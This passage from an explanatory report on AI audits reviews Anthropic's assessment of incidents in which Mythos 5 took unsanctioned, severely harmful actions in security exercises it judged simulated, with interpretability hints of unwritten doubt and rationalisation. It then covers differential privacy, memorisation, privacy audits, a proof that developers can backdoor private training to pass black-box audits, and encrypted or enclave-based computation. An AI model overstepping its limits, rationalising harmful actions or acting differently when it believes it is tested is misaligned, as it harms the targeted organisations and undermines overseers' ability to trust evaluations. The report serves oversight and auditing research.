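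Re-running has its own weaknesses. Another Claude model has to simulate the outside systems, and it can't do so perfectly. The edited transcript also still contains everything the model did earlier, so a re-run partly measures how inclined the model is to continue what it was doing. That inclination was strong. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of re-runs when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Models also graded the results, and staff could not check every judgement. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between versions of a transcript, because a grader that is too strict with one should be too strict with the other.

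An outside auditor could use this method without seeing any activations, but would need the exact model, the complete transcript and permission to edit the model's reasoning. The bank could re-run the mortgage customer's conversation with a different age only if it had kept her exact words, so an audit trail that held only hashes of them would not be enough.

### Reading the activations

Anthropic used two interpretability tools to look for differences between what the models wrote and what their activations represented. The NLA describes an activation in words. The template lens, or T-lens, scores a single word by measuring how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before that word in a collection of texts.

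Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19 per cent), NLA descriptions indicated that it was real, although the surrounding text did not raise the possibility. The T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often where the model was calling its environment simulated (11.6 per cent of token positions) than in similar passages (8.2 per cent). Both results are consistent with the model having doubts it did not write down.

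NLA descriptions of the models' answers to follow-up questions sometimes mentioned rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". The researchers counted an answer only if such remarks covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five attempts. They counted 103 of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless (about 4 per cent), and 10 of 210 answers from the internal research model. They found no reliable sign of rationalisation in answers where the research model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, which makes the result a little more credible.

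Anthropic nevertheless called the findings on Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. NLA descriptions can include made-up details, a score for one word is hard to interpret, and both tools are sensitive to how researchers set them up. The rationalisation result may also have arisen because the NLA was just describing the text, since in those answers the model was arguing that its environment was simulated. The 19 per cent would be more informative alongside the same measurement for an exercise that really was simulated, because if NLA descriptions called that environment real equally often, the tool would have detected nothing.

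This caution seems right, and the assessment's main conclusions would stand without the interpretability results. Anthropic's ranking of its methods is more debatable. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the July mistake came from trusting written reasoning, and the re-runs provided the best evidence against it.

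### What the audits before release had missed

Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models had found milder cases of both problems but had not shown that they could be this severe. The company had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits.

Anthropic had earlier trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which looks more significant in hindsight, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. It later trained a copy of the half-finished model with more of these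 exercises, and the copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It could reconstruct this much because it still had the earlier copy of the model and knew why it had chosen one version over the other. Ojewale and colleagues want audit trails to record decisions of this kind.

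Anthropic has since added to its tests simulated exercises that have no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The tests therefore can't show how often the newer models would take such actions against a real company.

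### METR's investigation

METR had published no findings on the four incidents by early December 2026, so there was no independent account to compare with Anthropic's. The agreement Anthropic announced in September gave METR an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and question employees, who may share confidential information. In July, Anthropic had also planned to let METR run the relevant models, which METR would need to do to repeat the re-runs with its own edits.

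The Decoder reports that METR had earlier wanted companies to log incidents systematically and to find out what "motives" lay behind the serious ones and how training and deployment had produced them. It also wanted independent researchers to do this work or at least review it. Anthropic's assessment answers much of the question about motives but less of the question about training.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic don't fill the gap. Jurkovic and colleagues used only the company's risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data but concerned AI systems that speed up AI research. Still, it shows that METR will publicly disagree with a company that gives it access. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's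 early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from that review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

For now, outsiders can check part of the assessment. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can count how often the model called its surroundings real. It has withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both investigated a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of AISI's security test. AISI published an independent report alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because AISI had run the test, it did not have to rely on Anthropic to find out what the model had done.

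## Training with differential privacy

The bank also claims that nobody can recover a customer's record from its mortgage assistant, which it fine-tuned on customers' old mortgage files. A language model's weights can store whole passages of its training text, so a stranger who types the opening of a letter from a customer's file might get the rest of it back. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined in 2006, is the standard way to put a mathematical limit on this risk.

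### How much models memorise

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in that data, and it reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.74 per cent of them. Because a good model can also guess predictable text, they repeated the test with 5,000 passages from articles written after training ended. The only match was a text that turned out to have been in the training data. With continuations of only ten tokens, the model matched 7.54 per cent of the training passages, but judging by its match rate on unseen text, about a quarter of those matches could have been guesses. A short match, such as a name and a street, is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised a record.

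A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. The same researchers counted a passage of a book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage of a newer book by the same author. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But with 100,000 attempts at each passage, someone could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word. Some of the remaining passages would take longer than the age of the universe to appear, even at a thousand attempts a second. A failed extraction therefore does not show that a model has memorised nothing, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also points out. Safeguards in commercial products only partly prevent extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering copyrighted book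 text from all four commercial models tested in 2025, including nearly the whole of one book.

Models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so someone who already has a copy of a record can try to work out whether it was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference, and it can be harmful even if the attacker extracts no text from the model. If the bank trained a model only on the files of borrowers who had fallen behind on their payments, anyone who found that a neighbour's file was in the data would learn that the neighbour had fallen behind.

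### The definition, and a survey with coins

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes one extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. S could be, for instance, the set of all models that would complete a particular customer's letter correctly. If ε is small, training produces such a model about as often without her file as with it.

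A survey shows how randomness achieves this. Suppose the bank asks customers whether they have ever hidden a debt from a lender. Each customer flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Someone who has hidden a debt says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The larger probability is three times the smaller, and the same is true for "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. (The two datasets here differ in one customer's true answer.) No single answer reveals much, but the bank can still estimate the total. If 350 of 1,000 customers say "yes", about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. The other 100 came from the 500 or so people who answered truthfully, so about 20 per cent of customers have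 hidden a debt.

The same arithmetic limits what an attacker can learn about whether a record was in the training data. If we ignore δ, seeing the result can multiply the attacker's odds that the record was included by at most e^ε. The table shows the highest certainty the attacker can reach from two initial levels of certainty.

| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | Starting from even odds | Starting from 1 in 100 |
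|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| ln 3 | 3 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper bounds, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. But at ε = 8 the mathematical guarantee alone provides very little protection, so a developer who relies on it is in effect relying on attackers not being very good.

The parameter δ allows a small exception to the limit. A program that published one of 10,000 mortgage files at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000. Designers therefore generally want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

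The guarantee also holds whatever people do to the model afterwards, as long as they don't go back to the data, so a cleverer prompt or a faster computer can't weaken it. Using the same records again does. If the bank trains two models on the same files with ε = 1 each, the combined ε for someone who has both models is at most 2.

### DP-SGD step by step

At each step of ordinary training, software works out from a batch of examples how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. The list of suggested changes is the gradient. DP-SGD, the standard private version, limits how much any one example can contribute and then hides that contribution in noise. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, set out the procedure, which in outline is:

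1. Pick a batch at random, so that each record has the same small chance q of selection.
2. Compute a separate gradient, gᵢ, for each record in the batch.
3. Clip it. If its length ‖gᵢ‖ exceeds a fixed limit c, shrink it to length c.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σc to every number in the sum.
6. Change the weights by a small multiple of the result.
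7. Add this step's privacy cost to the running total, and go back to step 1 until training is complete.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to

g̃ = Σᵢ min(1, c/‖gᵢ‖) × gᵢ + noise

Suppose the model has only two weights and c = 1. An unusual mortgage file has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary file has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. After clipping, any one file can move the sum by at most 1. If σ = 1, the noise on each weight is typically about that large, so nobody who sees the noisy sum can be confident that the unusual file was included.

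The random selection in step 1 gives further protection, because an attacker doesn't know which batches included the file. When the noise is fairly large, one common measure of the total privacy loss is roughly T × q²/σ², where T is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps doubles the loss, and doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter. Software called a privacy accountant converts the total into ε and δ.

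### The price in accuracy and computing

The noise stays the same size however many records are in the batch, so it can drown out what ten records have in common but hardly affects a batch of 10,000. Private training therefore needs very large batches, and it also requires more computation because it calculates a separate gradient for every record. For a given amount of computing, developers get the best results by training a much smaller model than they would without differential privacy.

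Clipping and noise also suppress information that appears in only a few records, including facts the developer wants the model to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI that were too recent for its original training. They prompted the model to write those 124 articles from their titles, and an automatic checker compared each claim with the real article. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8 per cent with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. The ε = 8 result was slightly below the 32.9 per cent scored without any fine-tuning. The loss was smaller on 231 science articles, whose subjects might have appeared elsewhere in GPT-J's training data.

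When the private models had not learned a fact, they made something up instead of leaving the fact out. Five graduate students who checked a sample by hand also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles, but their judgements often differed from the automatic checker's, so the percentages are only approximate. Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model learns a fact only if the fact appears several times in its training data. The bank's general rules on early repayment appear in thousands of files, so the assistant would probably learn them, but it might invent the terms of a mortgage that the bank had sold to only a dozen people.

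### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, in September 2025. Its developers used differential privacy throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch.

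The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so δ is close to one divided by the number of records. That is larger than usually recommended, but less worrying than it looks. With normally distributed noise, δ is not the probability that a whole record is leaked, and the same training run also satisfies the definition of differential privacy with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε.

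The report compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, reports that it performs on a par with non-private models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer design, so not all of the gap between it and VaultGemma is due to privacy. The largest proportional loss is in general knowledge, which fits the finding that private training makes isolated facts hard to learn.

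Google also gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples. It never reproduced the text that followed, either exactly or with small differences, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy sometimes did. This test is a useful check on the software, but the privacy proof is stronger evidence because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

Nobody appears to have released a larger model with private pretraining since. Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), but that protects only the fine-tuning data. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of differential privacy at production scale and concentrated on fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning might be enough for the bank, because its customers' files enter training at that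 stage. Whatever the base model had already memorised from the web is a separate problem that the bank can't undo.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups, as the earlier example of self-employed borrowers in one town showed. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply one found in many. A private model is useful because it can supply widely repeated facts, and these can include an embarrassing fact about one person as well as the capital of France.

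The guarantee covers one record, and a person may have many. By the simplest rule, the limit for k records is k × ε. If ε is 2 for each letter, a customer with ten letters in the training data has a limit of 20, which guarantees almost nothing. Google sampled some documents up to seven times for VaultGemma, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Web text rarely shows whose data it contains, so protecting sequences was a reasonable choice there. A bank knows which files belong to which customer, and could define D and D′ as differing by everything it holds about one person. It would still have to decide how to treat joint mortgages and guarantors. An auditor should check what counts as one record before assessing ε.

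Differential privacy is defined by comparing a model trained with a record to one trained without it. The comparison is the same whether the bank bought the record lawfully, collected it for another purpose, or stole it. Even a very small ε would not show that the customer had agreed to the record's collection or use.

The guarantee also covers only training. The assistant looks up customers' accounts while it talks to them, so a fault could show one customer another's balance, taken from the database rather than the weights. The bank could therefore prove a very low ε and still be wrong to claim that nobody can recover a customer's record from its assistant.

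### Checking the software

A published ε is proved for an algorithm, and the bank's code may differ slightly from that algorithm. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and reports 13 violations of the promised guarantees. The paper's tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a dataset with one record changed, replaying the recorded outputs at those steps. Any difference elsewhere in the program means that private data has leaked into a part that should not depend on it. The tool also measures how far the changed record moves the input to each noisy step. If the input moves further than the programmer assumed, the program adds too little noise.

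This method can locate a mistake and takes much less work than studying a finished model. However, it requires access to the code, and an outsider would still need evidence that the bank used that code to train the assistant.

### Audits with planted records

An auditor can also measure leakage directly. The older approach trained hundreds of models with and without a particular record. Steinke and colleagues showed how to do it with one training run:

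1. The auditor prepares a set of test records, known as canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor scores each canary, for instance by how well the model predicts it.
4. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
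5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and calculates the smallest ε that could plausibly explain them.

If δ is negligible and the auditor starts from even odds, each guess about an ε-private model is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The survey with coins is the worst case the definition allows. Suppose the bank claims ε = ln 3 and the auditor makes 1,000 guesses. On average, no more than 750 should be right. If 800 are right, the auditor can reject the claim, because a result that high would occur in fewer than one in a thousand audits if the claim were true. The auditor can also state with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at least about 1.25.

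Such an audit gives a lower bound on the true leakage, and the proof gives an upper bound if both the proof and the code are correct. Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 1.8 for an image classifier with a proven ε of 4, using white-box access that included the weights at every step of training.

With black-box access the bounds are usually looser, partly because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them, which makes ranking them less reliable. Liu and Xiong (2025) avoid this in *UniAud* by using artificial canaries. For a language model, they invent new tokens, pair them at random, and train the model to follow repetitions of one with repetitions of its partner. They then check whether the model rates the true partner as more likely than a freshly drawn one, so each canary provides its own comparison. The table gives results for models that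 predict labels.

| Audit | Access | Proven ε | Lower bound found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues, image classifier | White-box | 4 | 1.8 |
| Liu and Xiong, very simple network | Black-box | 8 | 2.7–3.8 |
| Liu and Xiong, standard image networks | Black-box | 8 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Ordinary training images as canaries | Black-box | 8 | 0.03–1.5 |

Liu and Xiong's rows come from models trained only on canaries, which test the training software rather than a model anyone would use. Liu and Xiong also developed a version that runs alongside normal training, with a small loss of accuracy.

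A bound of 1.3 in the last column could mean that the model leaks that little or that the auditor used a weak attack, so a regulator cannot take it as the value of ε. The number of canaries also limits how high the bound can be. Liu and Xiong calculated that an auditor who guessed all 2,000 canaries correctly could report a bound of only 6.45, and with 10,000 canaries only 7.83. Neither audit could have refuted a claim of ε = 8, even if the model had no privacy protection. Strict claims are also difficult to test. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found that better canaries helped less consistently at ε = 1, probably because the noise hid most of what the auditor was looking for.

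### Auditing without the developer's help

Canaries have to be added to the data before training, so the developer has to cooperate. Someone outside the company can at best compare records known to be in the training data with records known not to be. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) explains that this comparison can mislead when the two groups differ in other ways. If the first group is books from before 2020 and the second is books from after 2023, anyone can tell them apart by vocabulary and subject. An auditor who ignored this would find a serious leak even if the model had learned nothing.

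They correct for this by estimating from the records alone how likely each one is to belong to the first group, and they count as leakage only what the model reveals beyond that. In tests on a small language model and an image classifier, the corrected audits still found some leakage. The correction works only where the two groups overlap enough and the estimates are good. A mortgage customer would have a more basic difficulty, because she might know that her own file was in the data but would have no other customers' files to compare it with.

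### Why a passed audit cannot prove privacy

All these audits assume that the developer might make mistakes but won't try to deceive the auditor. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proved that a dishonest developer can pass any black-box audit. The proof adapts the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022.

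The developer starts with a differentially private training procedure and adds an exception. If the input contains a secret trigger, the procedure skips the privacy protections and can reveal the data. As in the 2022 work, the trigger relies on a digital signature, so an auditor without the secret key has no realistic chance of setting it off, however many tests they run. The same method works for a trained model that answers questions. In both cases the privacy guarantee fails completely, because differential privacy has to hold against everyone, including people working with the developer.

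The proof shows that no number of passed black-box audits can establish the claim, though it doesn't show how often developers cheat. Canaries are still useful, because an audit that finds too much leakage refutes the claim. To establish the claim, someone has to check the training itself, including that the developer clipped every gradient and added the right noise, either by inspecting the process or through a cryptographic proof that keeps the data hidden.

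Engineers often record the random seed, the number from which a computer generates all its "random" choices, in the audit trail so that they or an auditor can repeat a training run exactly. But anyone who has the seed can recompute the noise added during training, and the privacy guarantee no longer holds against that person. The bank would have to guard the seed as carefully as the mortgage files, or destroy it and give up the ability to repeat the run exactly.

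## Keeping data and models hidden during computation

Differential privacy limits what a finished model can reveal about the mortgage files, but somebody still has to hold the files to train it. Once the assistant is running, the company that hosts it can also read every question customers type. Several methods keep data hidden while a computer works on it. They hide it from different people, and the customer still has to trust someone or something with each method.

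| Method | Who is kept from seeing what | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The coordinator of training can't see the raw records | The coordinator, not to analyse the updates |
| Secure aggregation | The coordinator can't see any one participant's update | The other participants, not to help the coordinator |
| Secure multi-party computation | No single server can read the customer's data | The servers, not to pool what they hold |
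| Homomorphic encryption | The company running the model can't read the question or the answer | The company, to run the right model |
| Secure enclave | The machine's owner can't see the data or model inside | The chip maker, the hardware and the software in the enclave |

### Training on records that stay where they are

Suppose three banks want to train a mortgage assistant together but may not give their customers' files to each other or to the company coordinating the project. In federated learning the files stay with the banks. One round of training has four steps:

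1. The coordinator sends every bank the current model.
2. Each bank trains its copy on its own files.
3. Each bank returns an update, which lists how much each weight changed.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, counting banks with more files more heavily, and changes the model by that average.

If bank k has nₖ of the n files and its update is Δₖ, the new weights are

w′ = w + Σₖ (nₖ/n) × Δₖ

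Say the banks have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 files, and their updates to one weight are +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. The average, weighted by number of files, is 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.01. The coordinator adds this to the weight and starts the next round.

The coordinator never receives a file, but it may be able to work out what the files contain. In 2024 Petrov and colleagues recovered training text almost word for word from language models' updates, in batches of up to 128 passages. The coordinator in their experiments followed the procedure and only analysed what it received. Recovering data is generally harder when an update combines thousands of files, but a bank can't easily tell how much could be recovered from its own update.

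Secure aggregation hides the separate updates from the coordinator, which needs only their sum. Each bank first multiplies its update by its number of files, which gives 200, 300 and −600 in the example. Each pair of banks then agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one bank adds and the other subtracts.

| Bank | Its number | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | What it sends |
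|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | +4,000 | +1,500 | | 5,700 |
| B | 300 | −4,000 | | +2,700 | −1,000 |
| C | −600 | | −1,500 | −2,700 | −4,800 |
| Sum | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |

The coordinator sees only the last column. It divides −100 by the 10,000 files and gets −0.01, as before. Real systems draw the masks from a huge range and let totals wrap around, like hours on a clock, so a masked number on its own looks random. They also need a way to cancel leftover masks when a bank loses its connection halfway through a round.

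If banks B and C tell the coordinator their numbers, it can subtract them from the sum to learn bank A's. Adding differential privacy noise limits what the sum reveals about any one record. The masks also make misconduct harder to trace, because the coordinator can't inspect each bank's update separately. Bank B, for example, could send an update that teaches the assistant to favour B's loans.

### Answering a question the server can't read

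A customer may want mortgage advice without showing her finances to the company that hosts the model. Secure multi-party computation splits her data between servers run by different organisations. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a two-server version in which each number becomes two random-looking shares that add up to it, with totals again wrapping around at a fixed limit. With a limit of 1,000, she could split a debt of 430 into 812 and 618, because their sum, 1,430, wraps around to 430.

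| | First debt | Second debt | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 812 | 377 | 189 |
| Server 2 | 618 | 873 | 491 |
| Both together | 430 | 250 | 680 |

Each server adds up its own shares without contacting the other. Neither server's shares reveal anything about her debts, but the two results combine to the correct total of 680.

Multiplying two secret numbers, x and y, takes some preparation. Before the question arrives, a dealer gives the servers shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. The servers then reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other. These differences look random because a and b are random, and each server can use them to compute its share of

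xy = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

A language model does a vast number of such multiplications. It also needs comparisons and other operations that don't reduce to a few sums and products, and Ma and colleagues identify these as the main remaining overhead on fast hardware. In their security argument, they assume that both servers follow the procedure and don't collude, since two servers that pool their shares can read everything.

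Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. It lets the server calculate with encrypted numbers and get the encrypted result, which only the holder of the key can read:

decrypt(encrypt(x) + encrypt(y)) = x + y

In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) to run a language model with 8 billion weights. The customer's device converts her question into lists of numbers, encrypts them and keeps the key. The server runs all 32 layers of the model on the encrypted numbers and sends back an encrypted result. The encryption scheme supports only addition, multiplication and reordering, so the researchers replaced the model's other functions with polynomial approximations, which are accurate only within a range chosen in advance. Encrypted numbers can also go through only a limited number of multiplications, so the server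 regularly has to refresh them with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

Fan and colleagues assume that the server is curious but honest. A dishonest server could run a cheaper or more biased model on the customer's encrypted question, and the answer would still decrypt normally. The customer would need something else, such as a zero-knowledge proof, to rule this out.

### How much slower encrypted models are

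*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems of these kinds. The largest model any of them ran under full protection had 13 billion weights, a record that has stood since 2024, while the largest ordinary models have more than a trillion. The table gives published times for producing one token and the review's projections for a model with 70 billion weights. Without protection, a model of that size normally takes tens of milliseconds per token.

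| Method | 7–13 billion weights, published | 70 billion weights, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party, two servers and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | about 2 minutes |
| Multi-party, three servers | 164 seconds | about 27 minutes |
| Homomorphic and multi-party combined | 832 seconds | about 2.3 hours |
| Homomorphic, 32 questions at once | 52 seconds | about 7.6 minutes |
| Homomorphic, one question | about 28 minutes | about 4 hours |

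These projections are roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times slower than normal. The rows can't be ranked fairly, because the systems ran on different hardware and their measurements included different overheads. The first row, for instance, leaves out about 1.4 terabytes of keys that the dealer would have to deliver beforehand for the larger model. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems could be compared directly.

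Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token question on one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported 94.5 seconds for a similar task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only processing the question, not generating the answer. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, generated each token of the answer in under 100 seconds with a model of the same size. At about that speed, a 300-token answer would take about eight hours. A bank might accept slow computation for a single credit score from a much smaller model, but users would be unlikely to accept it in a conversation.

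### Hiding data from the machine's owner

A secure enclave avoids most of this cost because the processor works on ordinary, unencrypted numbers internally. It encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory with a temporary key that the machine's owner can't read. This isolation would be of little use if the owner could load dishonest software into the enclave, so the customer also needs evidence of what is running there. The process that supplies it is called attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the steps, which for a bank's customer would be roughly these:

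1. The processor hashes each layer of software as it loads it.
2. The customer's device sends the enclave a fresh random number.
3. The enclave returns a report containing the hashes, the random number and a new public key. The chip signs the report with a secret key, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
4. The device compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If they match, it encrypts the question with the new public key, so that only this enclave can read it.

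The random number stops the bank from replaying an old report. The hashes are useful only if someone trustworthy has examined the software and can rebuild it from its source code and get the same hashes. Otherwise, the bank could attest to a program that copies every question to its marketing department.

The measured slowdown varies but is tiny compared with that of encrypted computation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that H100 chips processed 4 to 8 per cent less text with the protection on. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models. On Nvidia's newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration and 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. They work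 for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so the lower figure may be a best case.

In exchange for that speed, users must trust the chip maker. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could break the protection only by colluding with the manufacturer, but this assumes that the hardware has no exploitable flaws. In October 2025 researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between the processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is available to the machine's owner, the person an enclave is supposed to exclude.

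### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Since 2024, Apple has used attested servers for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The system, Private Cloud Compute, is designed to keep no user data after answering a request, give staff no privileged access to running servers, and prevent anyone from directing a particular person's requests to a chosen machine.

Apple publishes the software and keeps a public log of the versions its servers may run. According to Converge Digest, each server sends the user's device an attestation of its software, and the device can check the software's hashes against that log. Apple could still write a version that leaked data, but it would have to put that version in the log, where outside researchers could find it. The arrangement therefore depends on researchers reading the software.

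Until June 2026 the system ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. On 8 June Apple announced that it would also use Google's data centres, as MacRumors (2026) reports. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the requirements are unchanged but that the new servers use Nvidia and Intel processors and a Google security chip. Users now have to trust more companies, and another firm physically controls the machines. According to CyberInsider, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware used for the system to guard against tampering in the supply chain.

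### Audits in which both sides keep secrets

The same tools can help an outside auditor who wants to test a secret model with secret questions. The developer can read any questions sent to its ordinary service, and they may end up in the training data of a later model, which would then score well without being any safer. If the developer hands over the weights instead, someone may steal them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect the auditor's secrets particularly badly.

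The nonprofit OpenMined has spent years building PySyft, software for this problem. In 2023 it worked with the video platform Dailymotion, and it has also worked on similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the Dailymotion pilot as a proof of concept in which outside researchers used the platform's private data about what videos people had been shown.

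In 2024 OpenMined tried an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the parties ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset, and neither side put a real secret at risk. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

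Google DeepMind did so in a trial it announced in August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call it the first double-blind test of a proprietary frontier-class model. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, the auditing think tank that Brundage co-founded, tested it with unreleased prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both parties had to approve the code before the enclave would run it. Google could not see AVERI's prompts or the model's responses, and AVERI could not see the weights.

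Hiding the code is harder than hiding the data, because each party wants to check that its own secrets won't leak through the other's program. PySyft lets each party black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. This did not fully work for Gemini, because rewriting the model's software to use only public functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI went ahead knowing that some of the code could be neither inspected nor checked against the list.

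The auditors had to trust Google in other ways too. Its cloud ran the enclave, its services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash. The trial would therefore have given limited reassurance to an auditor who suspected Google of cheating. It was a better safeguard against prompts leaking into training data by accident, which is probably the more common problem. The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no scores, so it shows that such a test is possible but not how well the model performed.

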